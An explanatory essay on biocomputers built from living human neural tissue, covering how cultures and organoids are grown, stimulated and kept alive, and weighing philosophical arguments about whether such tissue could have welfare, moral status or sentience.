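# The welfare of living neural tissue in computing systems: what is owed to it and how it could be assessed

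## What living tissue is used in computers, and how?

In a biocomputer, living neural tissue does part of the computing alongside conventional hardware and software. Laboratories grow the tissue from human stem cells or take it from animals, place it on a chip, and use software to send it electrical pulses and record its responses. Two companies lead the field, according to Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*. Cortical Labs, in Melbourne, sells a machine called the CL1 that runs on human neurons. FinalSpark, in the Swiss town of Vevey, keeps human tissue in its laboratory and lets researchers experiment on it over the internet.

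Brains are made of the same kinds of cell, so people have begun to ask whether such tissue could fare well or badly. This question involves four terms. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, though some authors use the word only for experience that feels good or bad. Valence is that good or bad quality, as in pleasure or pain. Welfare is how well or badly things go for a being from its own point of view. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and not only as someone's property or tool. Cell health is different from all four. A dish of neurons can be alive, well fed and firing normally without having any experience, and its good condition then benefits only its owner.

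### From a skin cell to neural tissue

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells push that voltage far enough, it swings sharply and recovers within a few milliseconds, and the neuron passes a signal on to the cells it connects to. Biologists call this voltage swing an action potential, and engineers mostly call it a spike. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that a typical neuron is silent most of the time. Nearly everything a biocomputer does with its tissue consists of provoking spikes and counting them.

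The neurons are usually made from human blood or skin cells. Chemical factors return these cells to a pluripotent state, in which they can become almost any type of cell, and further factors then guide them to become neurons. Neurons grown on a flat surface form a neural culture, a layer of connected cells without the structure of a brain. Cortical Labs uses cultures of this kind. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, the cells took 90 days to mature, and staining then showed cell types found in the cortex and hippocampus.

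Cells that float in a moving liquid clump together, and the clump begins to organise itself into a neural organoid, which resembles part of a developing brain. *Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, treats this self-organisation as the defining feature. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) describe FinalSpark's method in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*. Neural stem cells from a commercial human cell line first multiply in flasks. Staff then put 250,000 of them into each well of a plate, on a shaker turning 80 times a minute at 37 °C, and within a week the cells form small balls. The balls spend four more weeks in two successive growth media, which push the cells to become neurons and the support cells that accompany neurons in a brain. At 12 weeks the organoids are ready for the chip.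 Each is about half a millimetre across, with gene activity typical of the forebrain. Each contains about 10,000 neurons, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

Popular accounts often confuse organoids with flat cultures. Spichak, for instance, uses the phrase "2D brain organoid" for DishBrain, the flat culture that Cortical Labs trained on the video game Pong in 2022. The difference matters for claims about experience, because an organoid has at least a little of a brain's architecture, while a flat culture has almost none.

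An assembloid joins two or more organoids so that they form working connections. Most researchers build them to study how brain regions interact, but joining organoids can also change what the tissue can do. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, describes an experiment by Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team at the University of Tokyo, who placed one, two or three organoids on electrode-covered chips and waited more than two weeks while nerve fibres grew between neighbours. Synchronised activity showed that the organoids had connected. Every day for the next two weeks, the team stimulated two sites on each chip, 100 times per site, and used a machine-learning program to identify the stimulated site from the tissue's activity. At first the program did no better than chance, because the team had chosen sites whose effects looked alike. Over the two weeks it became more accurate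 for the networks of three, whose responses also became faster and more stable. In single organoids and pairs, the two signals remained hard to distinguish.

### Writing to tissue and reading from it

An electrode array is a chip whose electrodes both stimulate neurons and record their firing. To stimulate neurons, an electrode passes a tiny current into the tissue, which shifts the voltage of nearby cells until some of them spike. On FinalSpark's platform, the current is typically about one microampere and at most twenty. Stimulation pulses usually have two halves of opposite sign so that the charge cancels out. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026) explain in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* that accumulated charge can drive chemical reactions that degrade the electrode or damage the tissue.

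The same electrodes also record activity by measuring voltage 30,000 times a second. FinalSpark's software registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold set at six times the usual background noise. It ignores the first 10 milliseconds after a pulse, because the pulse swamps the recording. The recording is coarse because each FinalSpark organoid has only eight electrodes under it. Each electrode picks up a small group of cells, so most of the 10,000 neurons are not recorded individually.

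Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as a formula:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the input, such as a sensor reading. The function e encodes it as pulses, b is the tissue's response, and d decodes the resulting spikes into an output, y. Engineers choose e and d but have much less control over b, because nobody can set the strength of a single living connection the way a programmer sets a weight in an artificial neural network. They can leave b as it is and use software to interpret the result, or they can try to change it.

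### Tissue as a signal transformer

The first approach is often called reservoir computing. The tissue turns an input into a complicated pattern of activity, and ordinary software learns to read the pattern. The main example in the review *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* is Brainoware, a system in which human brain organoids on a dense electrode array produced the patterns and software used them to recognise speech and predict successive values of an equation.

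Another example is the Braille study that Liu and colleagues at the University of Bristol published in October 2026. They worked remotely on FinalSpark's organoids. One cycle ran as follows.

1. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across a raised Braille letter, and the sensor recorded for 400 milliseconds.
2. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode, and extracted four features from each: how much contact there was, how long it lasted, when it peaked and how much it varied.
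3. The software converted those features into settings for that electrode's pulses. These were the number of pulses (4 to 10), their length, their strength (4 to 20 microamperes) and a starting delay of up to 4 milliseconds.
4. The electrodes delivered the pulses and the organoid answered with a burst of spikes. In the team's earlier tests such bursts died away within about a tenth of a second.
5. Software counted the spikes at each electrode over the next half-second, which gave eight numbers.
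6. A classifier, trained beforehand on labelled examples, took the eight numbers and named a letter.

Then the next sample began. Nothing about the answer, right or wrong, went back to the tissue.

The team collected 1,300 samples by pressing each of 26 letters ten times at each of five depths. Guessing the letter would be right just under 4% of the time. When the classifier received the spike counts of one organoid, which were eight numbers, its accuracy ranged from 57% to 67% across four organoids and averaged 61%. With the counts of three organoids at once, or 24 numbers, it reached 83%.

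To check how much the tissue contributed to that result, Liu and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the settings of the pulses directly, with no organoid involved, and it scored 82%. Software had therefore already encoded the letter in the stimulation. Sending the signal through one organoid lost much of that information, and pooling three organoids recovered it. The tissue contributed spike patterns that differed reliably from letter to letter. Software did everything else, from picking out the features of the touch to matching each pattern with a letter.

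The paper's evidence for a further contribution comes from tests with noise. When the team corrupted half of the channels in four ways, the three-organoid system still scored between 68% and 83%, while the version without tissue scored between 55% and 67%. This is a real difference, but in the organoid version the team added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so it never reached the living cells. The result is good evidence that three overlapping readings of a letter survive damage better than one description of the pulses, but it doesn't show that neurons remove noise from an input.

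The experiment also could not test learning, because it gave the organoids no feedback. Tianyi Liu, who led the work, told Ferreira that the aim was never to prove that organoids "could read Braille like humans", and the paper describes the work as a study of encoding and decoding. FinalSpark was less careful when it announced an earlier version. Its *First Publication from a Neuroplatform User* (2025) presented the project as exploring whether organoids "can learn to recognise tactile information".

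In living tissue, b may change, although engineers who use tissue this way treat it as fixed. The Tokyo networks changed under repeated pulses that carried no feedback. Jordan and colleagues applied bursts of rapid stimulation to one electrode and found that the centre of the organoid's spontaneous activity had moved afterwards. A simple classifier could tell activity before the stimulation from activity after it with 95.5% accuracy. Tissue that receives a pulse train every second for a long session may well be changing too.

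### Tissue in a closed loop

The second approach tries to cause and steer such change through a closed loop, in which the tissue's activity changes the stimulation it receives next. Schottlender and colleagues use the term "synthetic biological intelligence" only for systems of this type, while "organoid intelligence" and "wetware computing" are looser terms that also cover work like the Braille study.

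The largest published example is the virtual-agent study by Zhou and colleagues, from May 2026. The agent moved around a simulated, walled grid of six squares by six, which contained a piece of food that gave off an odour. At each step, the software worked out whether the odour was strongest ahead of the agent, to its left, or to its right or rear, and expressed the answer as one number. It converted that number into a pulse rate and delivered the pulses to a culture on a CL1. The array recorded the spikes that followed, and under a fixed rule their location on the chip determined whether the software moved the agent forward, turned it left or turned it right. Reaching the food raised the score and hitting a wall lowered it. The culture then received more pulses as feedback, meant either to reinforce its response or to unsettle it so that a different one could develop. The cycle then repeated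 with an odour reading from the agent's new position.

The paper defines a favourable outcome as one that is favourable "from the perspective of the designer". In reports of this kind of work, "reward" describes what the pulses are for and leaves open whether they are good or bad for the tissue.

To find pulses that worked, the team tried 1,296 combinations of settings on 26 cultures, over 4,000 hours of interaction. Short initial runs cut the list to 64. The team then tested each of those four times, which gives some protection against lucky runs, and 12 showed consistent learning over several episodes. With those settings, the cultures outscored a deep Q-network, a standard learning program, that had taken the same number of steps. Because the comparison was short, it shows that the cultures gained more from a little experience, but not which of the two would do better with a lot.

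All of this took place in simulation, and the paper mentions robots only as a possible application. By October 2026, neural tissue had directed a physical robot dog, according to McRae (2026) in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. The figures from the grid world do not carry over to physical robots.

Researchers have also used organoids in closed loops. A team at UC Santa Cruz used electrical signals to train them on the cart-pole problem, in which a controller must keep a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. Feedback can also be chemical. In one FinalSpark experiment, a flash of ultraviolet light released dopamine into the liquid around an organoid whenever a standard pulse produced more spikes than before. The number of spikes generally rose over five hours and 240 rounds, but Jordan and colleagues say a single run cannot show that the dopamine caused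 the rise.

### Who can use these systems

Spichak reports that customers can buy a CL1 and grow their own cells for it, rent time on one through the company's cloud service, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the cloud service is now open to the public, with a programming interface for outside developers. The company's Melbourne site houses 120 units. A rack of 20 draws about 0.6 kilowatts, or about 30 watts per unit, and low power use is a large part of the company's sales pitch. Cortical Labs has also agreed with DayOne, a data-centre operator, to build what it describes as Singapore's first biological data centre.

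FinalSpark's platform is smaller. As Jordan and colleagues described it in 2024, it had 16 organoids in use at a time, four on each of four arrays, and outside users controlled them with short Python programs. Access was free for research but limited. In 2023, 36 academic groups proposed projects and the company chose eight. The Bristol team got access through one of the company's open calls. FinalSpark has since connected the platform to a large language model that can run experiments on the organoids by itself.

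Remote access also changes who makes decisions about the tissue. Early in 2026, a graduate student at a hackathon programmed Cortical Labs' platform to play the 1993 shooter *DOOM*. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, is proud that anyone can now build on the technology. Someone who has never handled a neuron or seen the dish can therefore choose the pulses a culture receives.

### Keeping the tissue alive

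Neural tissue on a chip has no body to feed it, and organoids lack blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surface and waste has to seep out. In FinalSpark's design, each organoid rests on a porous membrane above a chamber of nutrient liquid, called the medium, and a thin film of medium separates its upper side from the humid air of an incubator. A pump keeps the medium moving at 15 microlitres a minute. Every day or two, a second system replaces two millilitres of old medium with fresh medium from a refrigerator. Sensors track temperature, humidity, pressure, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and the system logs each opening of the incubator door because it disturbs the recordings. The CL1 has its life support built into the machine. Capital Brief's *The Australian startup building computers out of human brains* describes it as a "body in a box", with artificial kidneys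 and a waste system.

FinalSpark monitors its arrays for signs of poor cell health and faulty plumbing. A camera under each array is used to check for dying cells, contamination, an organoid that has drifted off its electrodes, or a change of colour that means the medium has turned acidic. Bubbles and overflows trigger an automatic alert to the operator on site.

The first organoids on FinalSpark's platform lasted a few hours on the chip. Improvements to the fluid system extended this to 100 days in the best cases. Organoids from the same recipe can live for years on a shaker, so the limit seems to be conditions on the array rather than the age of the tissue. One sign of decline is that the current needed to provoke a spike gradually rises as an organoid is used, perhaps because support cells wrap around the electrodes. Replacing the organoids on an array takes about an hour. FinalSpark did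 this more than 250 times in four years, using over 1,000 organoids. Staff replace all the organoids on an array together, so one that is still active can be removed along with one that has failed.

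## What would make neural tissue something that can be wronged?

When FinalSpark's staff clear an array and throw away an organoid that was still active, the company loses a working part. They wrong the organoid only if it has moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake. A thing can matter morally without having moral status. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers discusses an example from the philosopher Declan Smithies, who thinks a forest can matter only because of its effects on other beings. Tissue in a biocomputer could matter in the same way to the cell donor, its owner or an uneasy public. Someone who destroyed it carelessly would then wrong those people rather than the tissue.

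### Three kinds of experience

The usual view is that moral status begins with experience. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, set the threshold at phenomenal consciousness, the point at which there is something it is like to be the organoid. They would apply only the ordinary rules for human tissue to organoids below that threshold, because these could not suffer, and would add limits for those above it. They grant that an organoid might be unable to feel pain, because the brain has no pain receptors of its own. But the membranes around the brain do have them and might also develop, and an organoid might suffer in other ways, such as from sensory deprivation.

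This reason supports a slightly different line from the one they draw. Suffering requires bad experiences, and an organoid might have experiences that are neither good nor bad. Tissue can't suffer until it is conscious, and some conscious tissue might still be incapable of suffering.

*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a review of the legal issues by Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), distinguishes three things organoids could develop, starting with the one they think is easiest to reach: bare sensation, which feels neither good nor bad; experience that does feel good or bad; and developed cognitive capacities. Animal-welfare law offers a model for tissue that can feel pain, but lawyers have hardly begun to consider what tissue with only bare sensation would require.

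In *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) suppose that an organoid is conscious and ask what its structure would allow it to experience. One that resembled the visual cortex might experience a flash of light followed by darkness. One that resembled the limbic system, which has a key role in emotion, might feel primitive emotions. They call these inferences highly speculative. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks that existing neural organoids still lack the complexity that might indicate sentience.

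### What tissue could stand to lose

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and whether a flash of light would give an organoid any welfare depends on which of them is right.

Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse. If they are right, an organoid that saw flashes but found them neither pleasant nor unpleasant would have no welfare to protect, as Kataoka, Lee and Sawai point out. Tissue that could feel pain would have welfare however simple it was. The ability to think would affect its welfare only by giving it more to enjoy or suffer from.

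Another view is that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Some philosophers hold that a desire has to involve feeling, such as pleasure at the prospect of satisfying it, so tissue without valence could not want anything. Chalmers disagrees, citing neuroscientists who argue that separate brain systems handle wanting and liking, and that each can occur without the other. If a desire is only a state that drives a system towards some outcome, a system with no experience can have desires too. The culture that steered a simulated agent towards food might have them. Chalmers holds that desires without feeling matter morally in a conscious being, but says his views about beings with no consciousness remain unsettled.

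A third group adds objective goods, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, which benefit a being whether or not it enjoys them. On this theory, tissue might have welfare without valence, and perhaps without any experience. *Beyond consciousness* (Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, 2025) discusses the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's argument that people have some obligation not to stop a biocomputer from doing things that contribute to its own welfare. The paper applies this to DishBrain, the *Pong*-playing culture, which might "know" where the ball is and "achieve" something by hitting it. It argues that such knowledge and achievement differ so much from the human kind that they are unlikely to have the same value. That seems right, because otherwise a thermostat would also benefit from keeping a room at 20 °C.

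Chalmers suggests that knowledge and friendship are good only for a conscious being, because nothing means anything to a being that isn't conscious. This condition would exclude the thermostat. An organoid that consciously saw flashes would meet it, but would still need some knowledge or achievement worth having, and seeing a flash provides very little of either.

Developed cognition matters most to the ethics of killing. Koplin and Savulescu argue that a self-conscious being can have ambitions for its future, so even a painless death can harm it. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* cites two philosophers who treat pain and death differently. Peter Singer says that "pain is pain", but he considers killing a chicken less serious than killing a human being. Jeff McMahan makes a similar contrast between a person and a cow. If they are right, painlessly destroying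 an organoid that could feel but had no idea of a future would harm it much less than leaving it in pain.

Cognition might also raise moral status itself. According to Koplin and Savulescu, a more sophisticated organoid might be able to suffer more, or its interests might carry more weight than a simpler organoid's. Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, rejects the common practice of matching degrees of consciousness to degrees of moral status. This dispute has little bearing on biocomputers for now. *Beyond consciousness* argues that organoids are unlikely to develop sophisticated cognition in the foreseeable future, because isolated organoids don't interact with their surroundings and those in computers will probably stay small.

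### Why bare sensation is the hard case

People who write about animals have rarely had to decide whether experience without valence matters. Chalmers thinks pleasure and pain are among the oldest forms of consciousness in evolution, so nearly any conscious animal would be able to feel them. Neural tissue may be different, because a laboratory can grow something like a visual cortex without the structures that give experience its valence.

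The best-known argument that valence is unnecessary comes from Chalmers. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* characters, who perceive, think and pursue projects such as advancing science but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and concludes that a being can have full moral status without any capacity for good or bad feeling.

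Even if Chalmers is right about Vulcans, his argument gives little reason to think that neural tissue can be wronged. Vulcans have plans and convictions that killing them would cut short. An organoid that saw flashes would be much closer to another of Smithies's examples, a blob on the ocean floor that has occasional experiences of brightness and nothing else. Smithies thinks that nothing could make the blob's life go better or worse, so it has no moral status. Chalmers is "somewhat inclined" to give it partial status, but says he could be wrong. He is confident that beings that can feel pleasure or pain have moral status, and reasonably confident that those that consciously think or act do too.

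Smithies supports his verdict with the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Chalmers doubts the principle, and adds that a sufficiently rational blob would find its experience attractive. This reply is of little use for organoids, because an organoid that could appraise its own flashes would have gained the capacities that the example leaves out.

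There are two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to doubt that experience ever occurs without some positive or negative feeling, as Lavazza and Reichlin (2023) do in *Human Brain Organoids*. If they are right, every conscious organoid can fare well or badly. Chalmers replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. This is plausible, but his human examples all come from beings that also have feelings. The second way is to value conscious existence itself. Niikawa and colleagues mention an "existentialist view" on which destroying any conscious thing destroys something of intrinsic value, but they set it aside because few philosophers accept or discuss it. On this view, disposing of an organoid with bare sensation would be a wrong even though no stimulation could hurt it.

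*Playing Brains* (Milford et al., 2023) finds the same division in work on DishBrain and organoids. Some people think consciousness has value in itself, while others think it gives no strong protection against harm or killing. The case for protecting bare sensation is weak so far. A better reason for care is that nobody could easily tell whether an organoid had only bare sensation.

### Human origin, embryos and attitudes

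Some arguments for protecting neural tissue do not depend on its having any experience. The simplest is that the tissue is human. *Beyond consciousness* warns that if membership of the species carries special moral weight, laboratory animals are the wrong comparison for organoids, and researchers may need far stricter rules. An earlier paper, *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (Lavazza, 2020), argues that an organoid with some form of awareness would deserve special consideration for both its awareness and its human origin, and that growing such organoids to study consciousness would wrongly use them as mere means.

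Human origin alone is not enough to give tissue moral status, because it would also give moral status to skin cells in a dish, and Lavazza and Reichlin see nothing troubling in growing those. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* says that having neurons does not confer moral status either. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* instead ties moral status to capacities, such as consciousness, rationality and the ability to form preferences. However, Yokoro (2023), in *Some Perspectives on Moral Status of Human Brain Organoids*, proposes that future organoids might have moral status without sentience if they belong to the human "we". Yokoro's argument relies on the idea that an isolated human brain could be a human individual, but *Beyond consciousness* replies that an organoid is very different from a brain.

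Human embryos experience nothing in their first days, yet many countries protect them. Many laws forbid destructive research on them after 14 days, and Lavazza and Reichlin consider adapting that limit for organoids that could become sentient. But they note that an embryo tends to develop into a fully conscious organism, while an organoid will remain what it is. So anyone who protects embryos because of what they could become has no similar reason to protect organoids.

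Kataoka, Lee and Sawai start from the definition of death used in many countries, under which a person is dead when the brain irreversibly loses its capacity to integrate the body. By that definition, an organoid mature enough to integrate a body might count as a living human individual, and making one could amount to reproductive cloning. They place this in the distant future. In today's biocomputers, pumps and sensors keep the tissue alive, rather than the tissue sustaining a body.

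Lavazza and Reichlin's own argument is about the attitudes of people who use the tissue. They compare organoids with a fetus growing in an artificial womb for research. They argue that even if no child ever results, the procedure may encourage people to treat human life as something to manipulate, and that habit may spread to embryos and fetuses elsewhere. Using human neurons as computer parts could have a similar effect. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, which the analogy alone cannot confirm.

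On biocomputers, they concede that there is no moral argument in itself against using laboratory-grown human cells to improve a device, and they think appeals to dignity "seem easily overcome". A company could edit the cells' DNA so that it matched nobody who has ever lived. That might satisfy a donor who dislikes the thought of being inside a machine, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks human neurons deserve respect as such, because the edited cells would still be human neurons.

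The remaining argument, which Lavazza and Reichlin consider the strongest, is that many users would be disturbed. They compare the case with human meat grown in a laboratory, which might spare animals. If most people are strongly uncomfortable with it, they argue, there is no urgent need to change their minds. They accept that people might get used to it, and the objection would then disappear, so any obligation it creates is to the people who feel the discomfort. The same problem affects the claim, discussed in *Beyond consciousness*, that organoids have symbolic value because they resemble the brain. Critics reply that this value reduces to interests and rights that already count.

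### Whether being alive is enough

Neurons are alive, and living things can flourish or wither. Chalmers notes a common view that trees have some moral status although they are not conscious. He leaves open the possibility of a partial sort of welfare that "is not anything to a being".

If life alone gave cells interests, though, neurons would have no more claim to them than skin cells or bacteria. *Organoid Ethical Typology* (Gaillard, Pence and Botbol‐Baum, 2025) describes organoids that laboratories grow from a patient's tumour to predict which treatment will work. The doctor hopes to find a drug that kills the organoid, and hardly anyone would say that killing it wrongs it. Even a tree has a stronger claim to interests than an organoid does. A tree is a whole organism whose parts work together to keep it going, so it makes some sense to speak of what is good for it. An organoid is a fragment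 modelled on part of an organ, and it is hard to say what would be good for it apart from what its makers want from it. Lavazza and Reichlin say that an organoid without sentience has no interests.

Health is therefore a poor guide to welfare. Sentient tissue could look healthy on FinalSpark's cameras and still be faring badly. Pain in an animal depends on working neurons, so if an organoid can suffer, it might suffer more when healthy than when damaged, and damaged tissue might feel nothing.

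### Which thing would be the subject?

A welfare subject needs boundaries, but neither the walls of a dish nor the type of tissue determines them. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences between flat cultures and organoids as "a matter of quantitative changes on a spectrum". (Kagan's company, Cortical Labs, uses flat cultures.) The number of donors does not determine the boundaries either, since researchers have made a single organoid from the cells of several people.

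A single organoid might contain more than one subject. Niikawa and colleagues consider whether a conscious organoid would have a unified experience or several separate streams of experience, and they take neurons firing in synchrony as a possible sign of unity. Researchers have seen such firing in flat networks made from broken-up organoids, which suggests that it also happens in whole ones. But synchronous firing would not be enough to show that an organoid's experience is unified if unity requires anything more.

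Research on transplants shows how connections could change the number of possible subjects. An organoid that surgeons have just placed in an animal's brain has no inputs or outputs, and *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* raises the possibility that it is an "island of awareness", separate from its host. *Beyond consciousness* suggests that once the organoid exchanges signals with the animal's brain, it is probably just part of that brain, which would leave one possible subject instead of two.

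The Tokyo organoids, which grew nerve fibres into their neighbours, may have gone through a similar change. But pooling the spike counts of the Bristol team's three Braille organoids gave none of them any influence over the others, so if they were subjects at all, they remained three separate ones. Niikawa and colleagues also mention the philosopher Luke Roelofs, who thinks that parts of a brain are themselves conscious and that connections combine their experiences into one. On that view, three joined organoids might contain four conscious things, and it is unclear whether an ethicist who has counted the whole should also count the parts.

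The subject could also include more than the tissue. Some theorists think that consciousness requires a body with which a being skilfully interacts with its surroundings, which would rule out an organoid alone in a dish. A closed loop gives tissue something like a body, even if only a simulated one. The possible subject would then be the tissue, chip and software together. Shepherd's argument about activities that serve a system's own welfare also concerns the whole biocomputer.

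Suppose that three organoids, joined by nerve fibres, share a chip and a single closed-loop program, and that this system contains at least one welfare subject.

| The subject is | Number of subjects | What could harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Each organoid | Three | Pulses that feel bad to that organoid, or its destruction |
| The joined network | One | Bad experiences in the network, or cutting the fibres, which might injure it or split it into three |
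| Tissue, chip and software together | One, while the loop runs | Rewriting or stopping the program, even if every cell stays healthy |

Removing one organoid would kill a subject in the first case, injure one in the second, and perhaps only change a subject's parts in the third. A remote user who closed a session would do nothing to the organoids as separate subjects, but might end, or at least interrupt, the combined system.

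The number of subjects is also a poor measure of how much is at stake. Koplin and Savulescu want researchers to use as few potentially conscious organoids as possible. Joining three into one would lower the count, but the resulting subject might be able to suffer more than any of the three could alone.

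## Can the cultures and organoids in use today feel anything?

The cultures and organoids in use today probably can't feel anything. Most theories of consciousness require something that this tissue lacks, such as a working brainstem, senses or a body. The theories under which an organoid could already have experiences imply that much simpler things could too, including some electronic components. But the sceptical arguments vary in strength, and several hold for flat cultures but not for some assembloids.

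Part of the disagreement is about what "sentience" means. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues wrote that DishBrain showed sentience, meaning that it responded to stimuli through adaptive internal processes. Some neural cultures are certainly sentient in that sense. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, advises against this usage because in animal ethics and animal law the word means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Birch's argument is about this capacity, while most other authors ask about consciousness of any kind.

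### The missing brainstem

Scientists disagree about which parts of a brain produce sentience. Birch thinks they can at least agree on which answers deserve to influence policy, and lists five, from the strictest to the most generous:

1. Sentience requires mechanisms that only primates have, for example in part of the prefrontal cortex.
2. It requires the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain.
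3. Mammals need a neocortex for it, but another structure can do the same job in other animals, as the pallium may in birds.
4. The midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, is enough for a minimal form of sentience, but only in vertebrates.
5. The midbrain is enough, and so are structures that do similar work in other animals, such as the central complex of an insect's brain.

On all five views, a person whose brainstem has permanently stopped working cannot feel anything. This is why the law lets doctors take organs from registered donors who are brain-dead, even though some of their brain cells may still be alive. Today's organoids have no working brainstem or equivalent, so Birch concludes that scepticism about their sentience is appropriate.

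The five views agree about the brainstem for different reasons. If the midbrain itself produces experience, a cortical organoid lacks the essential part. If the cortex produces it, the brainstem only keeps the cortex in a state in which experience is possible. People who think a midbrain is enough for experience tend to take the sentience of fish and insects seriously, but Birch points out that they have the least reason to worry about cortical organoids.

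The argument is weaker if the brainstem only puts the cortex into a state in which it can support sentience. An adult's cortex depends on the brainstem it developed with, but an organoid has never had one and fires spontaneously anyway, so something else might conceivably put it in a suitable state. Evidence from brain death can't rule that out. Still, Birch knows of no organoid with sleep-wake cycles, which would be an obvious sign of regulation. Neuroscientists have also experimented on living cortex samples for many years without anyone suggesting that the samples were sentient.

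Birch argues that people should start considering precautions when a system becomes a "sentience candidate". The evidence must make sentience a realistic possibility that decision-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A bee meets both conditions, while a kidney organoid meets neither. Under Birch's "brainstem rule", a neural organoid of any size becomes a candidate if it grows or connects to a working brainstem that regulates its arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. The rule doesn't exclude other routes to candidacy.

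Biocomputers could plausibly have artificial substitutes for a brainstem, since software already influences when their tissue is active. FinalSpark's platform can also release dopamine, which midbrain cells supply in a living brain. These systems don't yet amount to a brainstem, because nothing switches the tissue between waking and sleep. But an engineer who found that cultures learned better with regular rest could write software to switch them between the two states, without intending to imitate a brainstem.

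### A brain that never had a body

Croxford and Bayne (2024) go further in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*. They doubt that any organoid without senses or movement is a plausible candidate for consciousness, whatever structures it grows. They look for constraints that proponents of most theories of consciousness should accept, rather than relying on a single theory, because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories and none has general support.

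One argument is that only a brain that has had a body, and has used it to sense and act, has a real chance of being conscious. Every brain known to be conscious has this history. Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness with reading. Someone might conceivably read without ever having seen text, but every actual reader has had a lot of practice. They also cite evidence that bodies shape brains. Genes lay down rough connections, and activity from the senses and muscles then prunes some and strengthens others. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten never gain normal sharpness of vision and struggle to perceive shapes, while people who develop cataracts as adults see normally again after surgery, even decades later.

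One objection is that dreamers have experiences while largely cut off from the world. Croxford and Bayne reply that dreamers' brains have a long history of contact with it. Similarly, electrically stimulating one area of a patient's cortex can affect how the patient sees faces, but nobody has evidence that the same piece of cortex would experience a face if it were kept in a dish.

The cataract cases are not enough to support this argument. The patients can see, though badly, so a lack of early input impaired their experience but didn't prevent it. All known conscious brains have had bodies, but this is unsurprising because until recently no brain tissue had developed without one. Croxford and Bayne accept that their observations don't prove the constraint, and claim only that the observations shift the burden of proof.

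Their other constraint, which is harder to escape, concerns representation. Most theories treat conscious states as representations, which are states that stand for something. Croxford and Bayne argue that a state represents something only if some system uses it that way. Seaweed that happens to spell "dragon" on a beach isn't the word unless something treats it as the word. An organoid might grow something like the map of the body's surface found in a human cortex, although they doubt that such a map would mature without signals from a body. Even if it did, nothing would use it, so it would represent no more than a 3D-printed model of the map does. They conclude that anyone who ties consciousness to representation should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars than about isolated organoids.

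Croxford and Bayne explicitly exclude "cyborg assembloids", which join organoids to a robot or computer, from their argument, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with them. A biocomputer that steers an agent is much closer to a cyborg assembloid than to an isolated organoid, so their argument does not cover every system now in use.

### What each theory asks for

In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (2024), the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik compares organoids with four families of theories of consciousness. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds the temporal circuit hypothesis, and Niikawa and colleagues include the enactive theory and panpsychism. The table combines these comparisons with Birch's remarks on the midbrain.

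| Theory | What consciousness requires | Organoids today |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theories | A brain that represents its own states | No sign of this, and no areas like those that do it in humans |
| Global workspace theory | Signals broadcast between distant regions of the brain | Synchronised bursts, but no comparable network of regions |
| Predictive processing | Predictions that pass down a hierarchy and errors that pass up it | Poorly defined layers and no outside world to predict |
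| Temporal circuit hypothesis | Alternation between attention to the self and to the surroundings | No ordinary senses, and no evidence of a self |
| Midbrain theories | A midbrain that combines information about the body and its surroundings | Mostly cortical tissue, with no body |
| Enactive theory | A body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings | None |
| Integrated information theory | A causal structure that integrates information | Probably present in a primitive form |
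| Panpsychism | Nothing beyond basic physical entities, though their arrangement affects the kind of experience | Probably enough for some experience |

Kosik's scepticism is based largely on anatomy. The upper layers of organoids don't expand as they do in the human cortex, where they contain much of the most complex circuitry. Organoids also usually lack blood vessels and microglia, the brain's immune cells, and often have no cells at their centre. Kosik also doubts the claim that an organoid matches a 20-week fetal brain, because it is hard to assign a small piece of tissue to any one stage of development.

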